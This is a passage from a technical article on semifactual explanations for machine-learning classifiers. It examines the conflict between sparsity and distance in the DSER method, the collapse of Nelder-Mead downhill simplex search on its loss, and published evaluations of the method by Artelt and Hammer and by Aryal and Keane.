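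| Norm | Hour alone | Income and credit score | All three | C_simple needed | C_simple needed without the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| L2 | 3 | 4.24 | 5.20 | 1.24 | 3.24 |
| L-infinity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

L-infinity removes the conflict only when some single feature can move as far on its own as any feature can in a combination. If the hour is left out of the example, income can rise by only 1 on its own but by 3 if credit score falls, so the L-infinity distance is still larger when one change cancels another. Using L-infinity also doesn't make the explanation more relevant, because the one feature it selects in the full example is still the hour.

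With yes-or-no features, distance and sparsity may be measured by the same number. *Even-if Explanations: Formal Foundations, Priorities and Complexity* (Alfano et al., 2024) defines the distance between two such inputs as the number of features on which they differ, which is also L0. A semifactual would therefore have to make the same number both large and small. Alfano and colleagues resolve this conflict by dropping sparsity, as Artelt and colleagues point out.

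### The same conflict in counterfactuals

Sparsity and proximity also conflict in counterfactuals, even though both favour staying near the original input. A counterfactual has to cross the decision boundary, and the shortest way across usually changes several features.

Suppose another refused applicant needs 6 more points. One standard deviation of income adds 3 points, one of savings adds 2, and one of time in the current job adds 1. The applicant could gain all 6 points by raising income alone by two standard deviations, a change of (2, 0, 0). But the nearest point by Euclidean distance is (1.29, 0.86, 0.43), which changes all three features in proportion to their weights.

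| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only: (2, 0, 0) | **2.00** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| In proportion to the weights: (1.29, 0.86, 0.43) | 2.57 | **1.60** | 1.29 |
| All equally: (1, 1, 1) | 3.00 | 1.73 | **1.00** |

Each change in the table is the best under the norm shown in bold. Under L2, the one-feature counterfactual is 25% longer than the three-feature one, so L2 proximity also works against sparsity. Under L1, the best counterfactual changes income alone, because income gives the most points per unit of change. Under L-infinity, which gives the sparsest semifactuals, the best counterfactual changes all the features equally.

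The reversal is easiest to see when all features have equal weight. Suppose crossing the boundary takes a change of D in any one feature, or D/k in each of k features.

| Norm | Semifactual: distance from moving k features by B | Counterfactual: distance from splitting D over k features |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | kB | D |
| L2 | √k · B | D/√k |
| L-infinity | B | D/k |

A semifactual search maximises the middle column, and a counterfactual search minimises the right-hand column. L2 favours changing extra features in both searches. L1 gives no advantage to spreading a counterfactual change across features, but gives the greatest advantage to spreading a semifactual one. Copying the usual L1 distance from a counterfactual method and reversing its sign therefore turns a measure that favours sparsity into one that works against it.

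Like Wachter and colleagues, *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) recommends L1 for changing as few features as possible. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023) explains solutions to shortest-path problems, and its explanations changed only a few features even when many were available, which the paper attributes to its L1 distance. The norm also affects how hard the search is. For classifiers that label a case by its nearest stored cases, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that finding the closest counterfactual is NP-hard under L1, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist. The results for L2 are more favourable.

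But L1 does not always give the fewest changes. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) overstates the case for L1 by recommending it because it "minimizes the number of modified features". Suppose the applicant's income can rise by only 1.8 standard deviations, which adds 5.4 points. Minimising L1 distance then means raising income by the full 1.8 and savings by 0.3 to get the other 0.6 points, for a total distance of 2.1. Raising savings alone by 3 would also be enough and would change only one feature, but its L1 distance is 3. *DiCoFlex* (2025) lets users adjust sparsity by choosing the norm. It describes this more cautiously, as a soft constraint that encourages small changes in some features without holding them fixed.

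### Do the two need separate measures?

Most of the counterfactual literature treats sparsity and proximity as separate properties. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes sparsity from proximity, the extent of the change, and treats L1 as connecting the two. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) lists them as two of seven widely used metrics. *GradCFA* (2026) gives each its own term in the loss, and counts a feature as changed only if it moves by at least a threshold the user sets. Direct use of L0 is less common. According to *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024), most research on counterfactuals minimises L1, L2 or some other distance or cost, and it names only one earlier work that used L0.

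Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) argue in *NICE* that sparsity is a special case of proximity, since counting changes is the same as measuring L0 distance. They keep the two separate mainly because earlier work did, though they add that a count ignores how large each change is.

Brughmans and colleagues also write that sparsity and proximity "often go hand in hand", and their experiments appear to support this. They ran ten counterfactual algorithms on 40 data sets with two types of classifier, and ranked the algorithms on each measure in every case. The correlation between sparsity and proximity ranks ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. It was higher for L1 than for L2 with both classifiers, as one would expect if L1 conflicts less with sparsity.

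These correlations probably overstate the agreement. An algorithm that found no counterfactual for a case received the worst rank on every measure, and some algorithms failed more than half the time. Those failures raise the correlations even though they produced no explanations to measure. The results for individual algorithms are less uniform. With a neural network as the classifier, the algorithm DiCE had an average rank of 3.67 for sparsity and 4.85 for proximity, while CFproto averaged 5.35 for sparsity and 4.08 for proximity.

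The design of NICE also keeps sparsity and distance closely aligned. It starts from the input and copies in feature values, one at a time, from the nearest stored case with a different decision. Every step adds one changed feature and some distance, and the stored case fixes how far each feature can move. One version of NICE chooses the feature that changes the model's score the most, and another chooses the one that changes it the most per unit of distance. The two versions often gave the same explanation, and their proximity ranks did not differ significantly. There is no reason to expect this alignment in a semifactual search, where each added feature makes the explanation less sparse but adds distance, which is desirable.

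Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, formally separate methods that minimise the set or number of changed features from methods that minimise a distance, and show that the results can differ. Their example is a classifier that suggests where to take a friend, given the weather and the friend's favourite activity. On a hot day with a friend who likes climbing, it suggests the beach. Changing the weather to either mild or freezing would change the suggestion. Each option changes only one feature, so a method that counts features returns both. A method that uses distance returns only mild weather, if mild counts as closer to hot than freezing does.

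Changes to non-numeric features can also cancel each other out, as the same classifier shows. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. It would still suggest the cinema if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. That semifactual changes both features, so no other could be more distant. But if the friend liked skiing and the day stayed freezing, the classifier would suggest the mountains.

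## How does downhill simplex minimise a loss that has no usable gradient?

Most methods for minimising a loss use its *gradient*, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each feature. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and many such steps usually lead to a minimum. Artelt and Hammer note that their loss "might not be differentiable for arbitrary models" and suggest a black-box solver instead, such as the downhill simplex method. This understates the problem, because one term of the loss counts changed features, which makes the gradient of little use whatever the model.

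### A loss made of steps

The sparsity term penalises every change to a feature equally, however small, so its value jumps when a feature leaves or returns to its original value and is otherwise constant. Its gradient is therefore zero wherever the gradient exists.

That leaves the distance term, whose slope points straight away from x. A gradient search starting from a change of (1, 0.1, 0.1) would go to (2, 0.2, 0.2), then (3, 0.3, 0.3), and would never undo any of the three changes. Estimating the slope numerically doesn't help. At (1, 0, 0), with μ = 1 and all weights at 1, increasing the second feature by 0.00000001 raises the loss by about 1, which gives an estimated slope of about 100 million.

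The certainty score also changes in steps. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree gives the same output throughout a box-shaped region, so the forest's output stays constant until the input crosses the edge of a box. A nearest-neighbour model that takes an equal vote among five stored cases can only output multiples of 0.2. Artelt and Hammer tested both kinds of model, along with Gaussian naive Bayes, whose probabilities are smooth. Even with a smooth model, their certainty score changes in steps because it depends on how many calibration cases score at least as high as the new case.

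Black-box solvers can run on such a loss, but most were designed for a different problem. Larson, Menickelly and Wild (2019) explain in *Derivative-free optimization methods* that most of the methods they survey assume a differentiable loss whose derivative the solver cannot access. This is usual when the loss comes out of a long simulation. The semifactual loss instead has no slope at some points and an uninformative slope at most others.

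### The algorithm

A *simplex* is a figure with d + 1 corners, or *vertices*, in d dimensions: a triangle in two, a tetrahedron in three. In 1962, Spendley and colleagues published a search that moved a simplex of fixed shape across the loss surface. Nelder and Mead (1965), in *A simplex method for function minimization*, let the simplex stretch and flatten to suit the surface. (George Dantzig's simplex method for linear programming is unrelated.)

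The 1965 paper left some comparisons and tie-breaking rules ambiguous. *Convergence Properties of the Nelder–Mead Simplex Method in Low Dimensions* (Lagarias, Reeds and colleagues, 1998) resolved these ambiguities. One iteration of its version goes as follows.

1. Sort the d + 1 vertices by loss. Let w be the worst vertex and c the centroid, or average, of the other d.
2. Reflect the worst vertex through the centroid to get r = 2c − w. If r is better than the second-worst vertex but no better than the best, replace w with r.
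3. If r is better than every vertex, compute the expansion point 3c − 2w, which lies twice as far from c in the same direction. Replace w with this point if it is better than r, and otherwise with r.
4. If r is no better than the second-worst vertex, contract. When r still beats w, the contraction point is halfway between c and r (an *outside* contraction), and it replaces w if it is no worse than r. When r doesn't beat w, the contraction point is halfway between c and w (an *inside* contraction), and it replaces w if it is better than w.
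5. If the contraction point fails its test, shrink: keep the best vertex and move each of the others halfway towards it.

The usual coefficients are 1 for reflection, 2 for expansion, and ½ for both contraction and shrinking. An iteration needs one or two evaluations of the loss, plus d more if it ends in a shrink.

Nelder and Mead stopped the search when the losses at the vertices were nearly equal, and Kelley (1997) uses a similar rule. Other versions stop when the simplex is small. The Python library SciPy requires both conditions, with every vertex within 0.0001 of the best one on each feature and losses that differ by no more than 0.0001. The documentation for SciPy's *minimize(method='Nelder-Mead')* also gives a default limit of 200 iterations or evaluations per feature.

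### A search that starts at the input

The method's behaviour on the semifactual loss depends on where it starts. According to the encyclopedia article *Nelder-Mead algorithm*, the first simplex usually includes the starting point, and one of the two standard shapes adds one point along each axis. The following calculation applies such a simplex to the published loss, with three features, all weights and μ set to 1, and no certainty penalty for any candidate. The search starts at x, and each of the other three points lies 0.05 standard deviations from x along a different feature.

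| Point in the first iteration | Change | Features changed | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the other three vertices | 0.05 in one feature | 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Reflection | (0.033, 0.033, 0.033) | 3 | 0.058 | 1.94 |
| Inside contraction | (0.008, 0.008, 0.008) | 3 | 0.014 | 1.99 |

The input is the worst vertex, so the method reflects it through the centroid of the other three. The reflected point changes all three features, which adds a penalty of 2. The inside contraction has the same penalty, so the method shrinks the simplex. The three points that each change one feature are tied for best. If the method keeps (0.05, 0, 0), the others move to (0.025, 0, 0), (0.025, 0.025, 0) and (0.025, 0, 0.025).

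Two of these vertices now change two features each and have losses of about 0.96. Reflecting either of them gives a point that changes all three features and has a loss of about 1.95, and the inside contraction has a loss of about 1.97, so the simplex shrinks again. Every later iteration also ends in a shrink, and the vertex at (0.05, 0, 0) never moves.

The search therefore returns a change of 0.05 standard deviations in one feature. This is as sparse as a semifactual can be, but it is very close to the original input. It is also not a local minimum, since changing the same feature by 0.06 would give a lower loss.

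Downhill simplex has trouble finding one-feature changes because they lie on three lines that meet at x, while a simplex must have volume. Its vertices can start on the lines, but each new point mixes the coordinates of all the vertices, so it nearly always changes several features. The same collapse happens whenever there are two or more features and the first steps are small.

Since the best vertex never moves, the first simplex determines the distance. With three features, the calculation returns a change equal to the first step for any step up to about 3.1. In these cases the simplex search contributes nothing, because the answer is the best of the three one-feature points it started with.

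With a first step of 4, the first iteration still ends in a shrink, but the second reflects the worst vertex to (3.33, 1.33, −2). That point changes all three features, but its distance of 4.11 gives it a lower loss than the vertex it replaces. By the fourth iteration the best vertex is (7.56, 0.22, −3.33), with a distance of 8.26 and a loss of −6.26. The simplex then keeps moving outward because the loss has no minimum.

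Starting away from x can have the same effect, even with small steps. Suppose the search begins at a change of (1, 1, 1) and takes first steps of 0.05. Every vertex has the same sparsity penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparisons. The first move is an expansion to (1.05, 1.05, 1.05), and the loss keeps falling in that direction. The same loss with the same weights can lead to a tiny change in one feature or an ever larger change in all of them, depending on the start.

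Artelt and Hammer do not specify a starting point, first simplex, bounds or rounding in their paper, so the calculation does not reconstruct their experiments. But it suggests one possible reason why DSER's explanations were the closest to the input in Aryal and Keane's 2024 tests, even though DSER's loss includes a term that rewards distance.

### What the default settings do

SciPy builds its first simplex by multiplying each feature of the starting point by 1.05 in turn, or setting it to 0.00025 if it is zero. Optunity, a Python library for tuning model settings, copies these numbers. MATLAB's fminsearch uses them too, according to a forum question, *Nelder-Mead initial simplex size* (Bleibtreu, 2016). Bleibtreu's search performed badly because the first simplex was too small.

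SciPy's first steps each change one feature by 5% of its value. On standardised data, where zero is the average, these steps are larger for more unusual values and always lead away from the average. Suppose a bank has refused an applicant whose income is 2 standard deviations below average and whose credit score is 1 below, and who applied at an hour 0.4 above average. Starting at x, the first steps are −0.1 for income, −0.05 for credit score and +0.02 for the hour. If the certainty terms stay at zero, the income vertex has the lowest loss and the search collapses onto it. The resulting explanation is "even if your income had been slightly *lower*, we would still have refused." The certainty floor is meant to discourage such trivial claims, but a change this small may not affect a step-shaped certainty score.

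SciPy's stopping rule also fits this loss badly. In the trace with steps of 0.05, the simplex is small enough to pass the size test after nine shrinks. But it still has vertices that change two features, with losses near 0.95, while the best vertex has a loss of −0.05. The losses differ by about 1 however small the simplex gets, so the search continues without improving the answer, at five evaluations per iteration, until floating-point rounding merges the vertices or it reaches the limit of 600 evaluations.

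SciPy lets the user supply a different first simplex, but software built on it may not. For example, the Nelder–Mead optimiser in ceml, a toolbox for counterfactuals that Artelt maintains, takes the loss, a starting point, a tolerance and an iteration limit, but has no setting for the first simplex.

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) found similar behaviour in a test on counterfactuals, reported in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*. They ran SciPy's Nelder–Mead search with default settings, except for a limit of 100 iterations. Their loss was the sum of three parts: half the average change per feature, as a fraction of that feature's range; half the fraction of features changed; and 1 if the candidate did not receive the desired decision. They used five data sets, on subjects such as credit risk and house prices, and kept the best of five runs for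 each case.

Nelder–Mead found a counterfactual in 3% to 14% of cases when the model was a random forest, and in 9% to 51% when it was a neural network. Virgolin and Fracaros's own genetic algorithm succeeded every time. When Nelder–Mead succeeded, its counterfactuals had nearly the same loss as the genetic algorithm's. Virgolin and Fracaros suggest that Nelder–Mead explores a small neighbourhood of x particularly well but fails when the nearest counterfactuals are further away.

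Their loss would produce this result if the search started at the input x with small steps. The loss at x is 1 because x has the wrong decision. Changing one feature slightly without crossing the decision boundary raises the loss slightly, and changing every feature slightly raises it to about 1.5. Reflections and contractions therefore fail, and the simplex shrinks onto x unless one of the first few points crosses the boundary.

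The method was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it treated categories such as marital status as if they were numbers. That can't be the main explanation for its low success rates, since they were still just 4% and 9% on the house-price data, which had only one categorical feature. When a search confined to the neighbourhood of x succeeds, it can produce good counterfactuals because those lie close to x, but good semifactuals lie further away.

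### What the convergence theorems cover

Downhill simplex was widely used for more than thirty years before anyone proved much about it. In 1998, Lagarias and colleagues analysed it on *strictly convex* functions (bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches) that rise on every side. They proved that the search always converges to the minimum when there is one variable. For two variables, they proved only that the losses at the triangle's vertices approach a common value and that the triangle shrinks towards zero size. They did not prove that this happens at the minimum, or even that the triangles settle on a single point.

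No proof could guarantee the minimum for all such functions of two variables, because K. I. M. McKinnon found a counterexample, also published in 1998. Lagarias, Poonen and Wright (2011), in *Convergence of the restricted Nelder–Mead algorithm in two dimensions*, give its smoothest form:

f(x, y) = 2400|x|³ + y + y² for x ≤ 0, and 6x³ + y + y² for x ≥ 0

Here x and y are two numbers. The minimum is at (0, −½), where f is −¼. The search starts from the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1, 1) and roughly (0.84, −0.59). It then performs inside contractions forever, and the triangle flattens as it closes in on (0, 0), where f is 0. The surface still slopes there, with f falling as y decreases.

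In the semifactual trace, as in McKinnon's example, the best of the original vertices never changes. Unlike McKinnon's example, the trace consists entirely of shrinks, which the 1998 paper proves cannot occur on a strictly convex function. The semifactual loss is not convex, so theorems about strictly convex functions don't apply to it. The distance reward makes the loss decrease in every direction away from x, and the sparsity penalty adds jumps. The loss also has no minimum.

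Later results mostly change the method or restrict the functions further. Lagarias, Poonen and Wright removed the expansion step and proved that this version always finds the minimum of a function of two variables that rises on every side, has continuous second derivatives and curves upwards at every point. They noted that nobody yet knew whether the original method always finds the minimum, even for x² + y². Kelley's version restarts the search with a new simplex when the loss isn't falling fast enough. Larson and colleagues report that restarting doesn't guarantee convergence, as one of Kelley's own examples shows.

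*Complexity Analysis of the Regular Simplicial Search Method* (2025) reviews two further results. Tseng's 1999 version keeps the simplex from becoming too flat and requires a sufficient decrease at each step, which guarantees that it reaches a stationary point, where the surface is level. More recently, Galántai rewrote the original method in matrix form and proved that it converges for up to eight variables. This can't mean that it always reaches the minimum, because it fails to do so in McKinnon's example, which has only two variables.

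The method also slows down as the number of features grows. In *Implementing the Nelder-Mead simplex algorithm with adaptive parameters*, Gao and Han (2010) explained this by studying how much the expansion and contraction steps reduce the loss on uniformly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. They then made the coefficients depend on the number of variables, d, which improved performance in their experiments. For example, their shrink step multiplies each vertex's distance from the best vertex by 1 − 1/d instead of ½.

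SciPy offers these coefficients as an option that is off by default. They would make little difference to the collapse. With three features, each shrink would leave the vertices at two thirds of their previous distance from (0.05, 0, 0) instead of half, but they would still converge to that point.

Lagarias and colleagues concluded in 1998 that the main mystery was why downhill simplex tends to work so well in practice, noting its rapid early progress on many problems. That record is a fair reason to try the method on a smooth loss with a few variables, but it is little evidence of how the method will perform when the loss is lower at points on thin lines.

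### Larger first steps and restarts

The simplest fix is to start with a larger simplex. The documentation on Engee for Optim.jl, a Julia optimisation package, advises starting with "a relatively large simplex". Bleibtreu quotes advice to make the initial simplex cover almost the entire possible range and let the method shrink it from there.

On the semifactual loss, a larger initial step gives a more distant explanation, but it may also cross the decision boundary. If an applicant is still refused after a change of 2 in income but approved after a change of 3, an initial step of 3 puts a vertex among the approved cases. The distance reward at that vertex can outweigh the feasibility penalty, so the simplex can converge to an invalid point unless the feasibility weight is large or the search discards every candidate that changes the decision. Very large initial steps can also cause the runaway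 described above.

The encyclopedia article lists a regular simplex, with all edges equal, as the other standard starting shape, but it suits this loss badly. Edges of a regular simplex meet at 60°, while the feature axes meet at 90°, so at most one of the edges leaving x can lie along an axis. The vertices at the ends of the other edges would change at least two features from the start.

Another common fix is to restart the search from the best point with a fresh simplex. *Learning Interaction Kernels for Nonlocal Bacterial Growth Models* (2026) does this with SciPy's downhill simplex when fitting a model of bacterial growth. It keeps restarting until a restart improves the best loss by less than 0.01%, or until time runs out.

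Such restarts help on the semifactual loss, but slowly. A fresh simplex around (0.05, 0, 0) with the same step of 0.05 includes the point (0.10, 0, 0), and the search collapses onto that point. Each run adds 0.05, so reaching a change of 3 takes 60 runs. SciPy's steps are proportional to the feature's value, so they grow with each run, but adding 3 to a feature that started at 1 still takes 29 runs. The restarts also never switch features, because changing a second feature brings a penalty. The explanation therefore uses whichever feature the first run selected, perhaps just because its value was the most unusual.

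Restarting with a smaller step would hardly help here. *Multidimensional derivative-free optimization. A case study on minimization of Hartree-Fock-Roothaan energy functionals* (2025), which applies the method to a problem in quantum chemistry, rebuilds the simplex around the best point with a reduced step. This is sensible when the search is already near a minimum. But if the step halved at each restart, the changes here would be 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, and their total would never reach 0.1.

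### Rounding small changes to zero

If a search ends at a change of (3, 0.08, −0.06), one can round the two small changes to zero and report only the first. The model then has to classify the rounded point, because one of the small changes may have been keeping the decision the same. Rounding doesn't fix the collapsed search. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, it turns a change of 0.05 back into the original input.

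Building the tolerance into the loss works better, so that a feature counts as changed only if it moves by at least 0.1. The thin lines become corridors, 0.2 wide in each of the other features, and a simplex with volume can fit inside one. In the three-feature example, the first reflection no longer incurs a penalty, and the search expands to (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) instead of shrinking. It can keep moving without penalty until two features reach the threshold, and after that only along a corridor. But nothing guarantees that the search will enter a corridor, and a simplex that is large compared with the corridor incurs the same penalties as before. Any small changes left at the end still need rounding, and the decision then has to be checked again.

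### Fixing the features before searching

A more reliable fix is to select the features before running downhill simplex, hold all the others at their original values, and search only over the selected ones. If at most μ features are selected, the sparsity penalty is always zero and adds no jumps to the loss. The ceml toolbox has an option of this kind for counterfactuals, a whitelist of the features that may change.

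With a single feature, the simplex is a pair of points on a line. Suppose the feature can change by up to 3 before it reaches the edge of the data or the decision changes, and the search discards anything beyond that. Starting from changes of 0 and 0.05, the method reflects and expands to 0.15, then 0.35, 0.75 and 1.55. The next expansion, to 3.15, is out of bounds, so the method keeps the reflected point at 2.35 and then closes in on 3. The same algorithm with the same first step got stuck at 0.05 when all three features were free to change.

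Each feature needs two runs, one upwards and one downwards, because the first step determines the direction. A case with 20 features therefore takes 40 short runs, from which one can pick the result with the lowest loss. Taking the best result for each feature and reporting the top few also gives several diverse explanations. Pairs of features require more runs, since 20 features form 190 pairs, each with four combinations of directions.

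Because the steps grow, the search can skip over values at which the model would approve the application. Between 0.75 and 1.55, it tests only 1.15, and the model might approve at 1.3. The explanation "even if your income had been 3 standard deviations higher, we would still have refused" would still be true, but most people would take it to cover every smaller rise as well. Checking a few evenly spaced values between the input and the result would require a few more queries, but would catch all but the narrowest ranges where the model approves.

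## What kind of explanations does the method produce in tests?

In published tests, DSER's explanations change about one feature on average but stay close to the input.

### Explaining rejections caused by noise

Artelt and Hammer tested their method in 2022 on four data sets. *Wine* contains 13 chemical measurements for each of 178 wines, from which a model predicts the grower. *Breast cancer* has 569 samples and 30 features, and the model predicts whether a sample is malignant. *Flip* covers 118 patients with 12 features, and the model predicts fibrosis, or scarring, of the liver. *T21* covers more than 50,000 pregnancies with 18 features, and the model predicts chromosomal abnormalities such as trisomy 21, which occur in 0.8% of cases.

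For each data set they trained a nearest-neighbour model, a naive Bayes model and a random forest, each with a reject option based on credibility. They then created rejections with a known cause:

1. Choose 30% of the features at random and add Gaussian noise to them in the test data.
2. Keep only the cases that the model accepted before the noise and rejects after it.
3. Compute three diverse semifactuals for each of these cases.

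They repeated this in five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, or *folds*, and tests on each in turn. An explanation counted as feasible if the model still rejected x' and was at least as certain about x' as about x. *Recall* is the share of the noisy features that the explanations change. The table gives a range where the three models differ.

| Data set | Feasibility, nearest neighbours | Feasibility, naive Bayes | Feasibility, random forest | Share of features changed | Recall |
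|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Breast cancer | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Flip | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.11–0.21 |
| T21 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.11–0.12 |

Most explanations were feasible, except with naive Bayes on Flip and T21. Feasibility on Flip was also lower with the other two models, and Artelt and Hammer suspect that their settings did not suit that data set.

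The reported variances support this suspicion. On Flip, the means of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 have variances of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. Numbers between 0 and 1 can vary that much around those means only if every one is exactly 0 or 1. Most likely, the explanations in each fold were either all feasible or all infeasible, and they were all feasible in two of the five folds for naive Bayes, three for the random forest and four for nearest neighbours. (The variance can't be over single explanations, because the mean of 0.89 on breast cancer would then have a variance of about 0.10, and the reported figure rounds to zero.) If whole folds did succeed or fail together, failure would depend mainly on the fitted model and its threshold, which can differ from fold to fold, and less on the individual patient. Each fold had only about 24 patients, so these figures may rest on very few rejections.

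The explanations were sparse in every setting, changing between 1 and 1.35 features on average, allowing for rounding. They were also diverse. In 11 of the 12 settings, the three explanations for a case had no features in common.

### Did the explanations avoid the cause of the rejection?

Artelt and Hammer describe low recall as "kind of better" because the noisy features caused the rejection, and a semifactual is supposed to point to features that did not. They therefore take the low values in the table as a sign that the method identifies irrelevant features.

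But any explanation that changes one feature will have low recall. If a method picks one of the 13 wine features at random to change, each noisy feature has a 1 in 13 chance of being chosen, so the expected recall is 1/13, or about 0.08. In general, the expected recall of a random choice equals the share of features chosen.

Whether DSER did better than chance therefore depends on how Artelt and Hammer calculated recall, which their definition doesn't specify. If they calculated it for each explanation separately, choosing features at random would give a recall equal to the share of features changed. DSER's recall is higher than that in all 12 settings, so it would have chosen noisy features more often than chance. If they calculated it for the three explanations together, random choice would give a recall about three times as high, because the three change different features. DSER's recall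 is lower than that in all 12 settings, which would support their reading.

A similar experiment in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* gives some further support. Artelt and colleagues used the same data sets, types of model and share of noisy features, but aimed for explanations that would find the cause. They fitted a decision tree to the neighbourhood of each rejected case, then used either the tree's most important features or a counterfactual for the tree as the explanation. Recall was 0.18 to 0.58 for the important features and 0.04 to 0.50 for the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals had higher recall than DSER's semifactuals in 11 of 12 settings, and in a separate test without noise they too changed only about one feature on average.

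However, the two papers may not have calculated recall in the same way. With nearest neighbours on the breast cancer data, where 9 of the 30 features were noisy, the counterfactuals had a recall of 0.23. If recall is the share of noisy features that the counterfactuals changed, they changed at least two noisy features on average. In the test without noise, they changed only 1.25 features in total. Either the counterfactuals changed more features when there was noise, or this recall is not simply the share of noisy features changed.

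### The missing distances

Artelt and Hammer did not report how far their semifactuals were from the input, a serious omission because a negligible change can do well on everything they did report. Take the explanation "even if the wine's alcohol content had been 0.001 standard deviations higher, the model would still have declined to classify it." It changes one feature of 13 and will almost always leave the model's certainty unchanged. Three such explanations, each about a different feature, would also count as perfectly diverse. The 2022 results therefore show that the method can find valid changes to single features, but not that these changes are large enough to be useful as explanations.

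### Eight methods on ordinary decisions

In 2024, Aryal and Keane compared DSER with seven other methods, measuring distance on seven data sets: Adult Income, Blood Alcohol, Default Credit Card, Diabetes, German Credit, HELOC (home-equity credit lines) and Lending Club. All are ordinary two-class problems. According to Aryal and Keane's 2026 paper, the data sets have 5 to 23 features and 392 to about 39,000 cases.

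They scored the explanations on five metrics:

- **Distance** is the Euclidean distance from the input to the explanation. Higher is better.
- **Sparsity** is 1 divided by the number of changed features, so one change scores 1 and two changes score 0.5. Higher is better.
- **Plausibility** is the Euclidean distance from the explanation to the nearest training example. Lower is better.
- **Robustness** measures how steady the explanation is when the input moves slightly. Aryal and Keane made 100 small alterations to each input and took the largest ratio of the explanation's movement to the input's. They then reversed the score, so higher is better.
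- **Confusability** measures how easily one could mistake the explanation for a case with the other decision. Aryal and Keane divided its distance from the core of the other class by its distance from the core of its own class, then subtracted the result from 1. Lower is better.

The table shows distance and sparsity on two of the data sets, sorted by distance on Adult Income. Aryal and Keane normalised the scores to between 0 and 1.

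| Method | How it produces an explanation | Distance, Adult Income | Sparsity, Adult Income | Distance, HELOC | Sparsity, HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-GEN | constructs a case, rewarding distance and plausibility | 0.518 | 0.33 | 0.950 | 0.07 |
| C2C-VAE | blends the input with a case from the other class inside a neural network | 0.488 | 0.10 | 0.586 | 0.05 |
| DiCE | constructs a case by random search | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.494 | 0.74 |
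| Local-Region | picks the stored neighbour with the most marginal probability | 0.364 | 0.19 | 0.506 | 0.06 |
| MDN | picks a stored case that is far away on one feature | 0.255 | 0.53 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| KLEOR | picks a stored case close to one with the other decision | 0.176 | 0.42 | 0.446 | 0.06 |
| PIECE | moves unusual features towards values typical of the other class | 0.124 | 0.78 | 0.194 | 0.84 |
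| DSER | minimises the five-term loss | 0.024 | 0.99 | 0.038 | 0.94 |

DSER had the lowest distance on all seven data sets, with scores from 0.024 to 0.042. The next-lowest score was between 1.8 and 5.4 times as high. Aryal and Keane do not describe how they normalised the scores, so these ratios are approximate, and readers can't convert a score of 0.024 into standard deviations.

DSER's sparsity ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. It was the best or joint best on every data set except Lending Club, where PIECE scored 0.96 and DSER 0.85. C2C-VAE scored 0.05 on HELOC, which means it changed all 20 features. S-GEN's explanations were the furthest away on both data sets in the table, but on HELOC they changed fewer features than C2C-VAE's, about 14.

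The results for DiCE show that explanations can be fairly sparse without staying so close to the input. On Adult Income, DiCE's explanations were further from the input and sparser than those of Local-Region, MDN and KLEOR. On HELOC, they were nearly as far away as Local-Region's but changed far fewer features. However, DiCE had the worst plausibility score of the eight methods on Adult Income, 0.201, compared with 0.062 for DSER.

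The comparison was somewhat uneven. Aryal and Keane restricted which features PIECE, DiCE and S-GEN could change on some data sets. They also adapted PIECE to work with tables, whereas its developers had demonstrated it on images.

### Robust but confusable

DSER's robustness was at least 0.984 on every data set, close to the maximum. High robustness is limited evidence of a good explanation, because a method that returned the input unchanged would also be very robust. Its output would move exactly as far as the input does. Explanations that barely differ from the input share this advantage.

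DSER had the worst possible confusability score, 1.0, on Adult Income, German Credit and Lending Club, and the second-worst of the eight methods on Diabetes and HELOC. Its explanations were very close to the inputs, so they would be about as confusable as the inputs were. The inputs may therefore have been confusable already, even though they belong to the right class. DSER might also have made small moves towards the other class. The inputs' own confusability scores would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Aryal and Keane don't report them.

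It is also debatable whether high confusability is a fault in a semifactual, since *a fortiori* arguments favour marginal cases. In *Testing Most Distant Neighbor (MDN) Variants for Semi-Factual Explanations in XAI*, a workshop paper from the same year, Aryal and Keane measured the distance from each semifactual to the nearest case with the other decision and counted a shorter distance as better. Moving a semifactual towards the decision boundary could therefore improve its score in this evaluation and worsen it in the one that penalises confusability.

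### Could the weights explain the short distances?

A heavy penalty on the number of changed features can also reduce the distance of explanations, because changing fewer features usually means a smaller total change. In the workshop paper, Aryal and Keane compared MDN's original scoring formula with one that divides the score by the number of features that differ, which gives sparsity more influence. MDN scores every stored case in the right class and picks the best, so there is no solver that could get stuck. With the new formula, the average distance fell on five of the seven data sets, including from 0.392 to 0.271 on Adult Income and from 0.737 to 0.181 on Lending Club. It rose on Blood Alcohol and German Credit.

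The effect should be weaker for DSER, which constructs its explanations instead of choosing among real cases. A heavy sparsity penalty can restrict DSER to changing one feature without limiting the size of the change. If C_sim is positive, a larger change to that feature lowers the loss until the certainty terms outweigh the gain.

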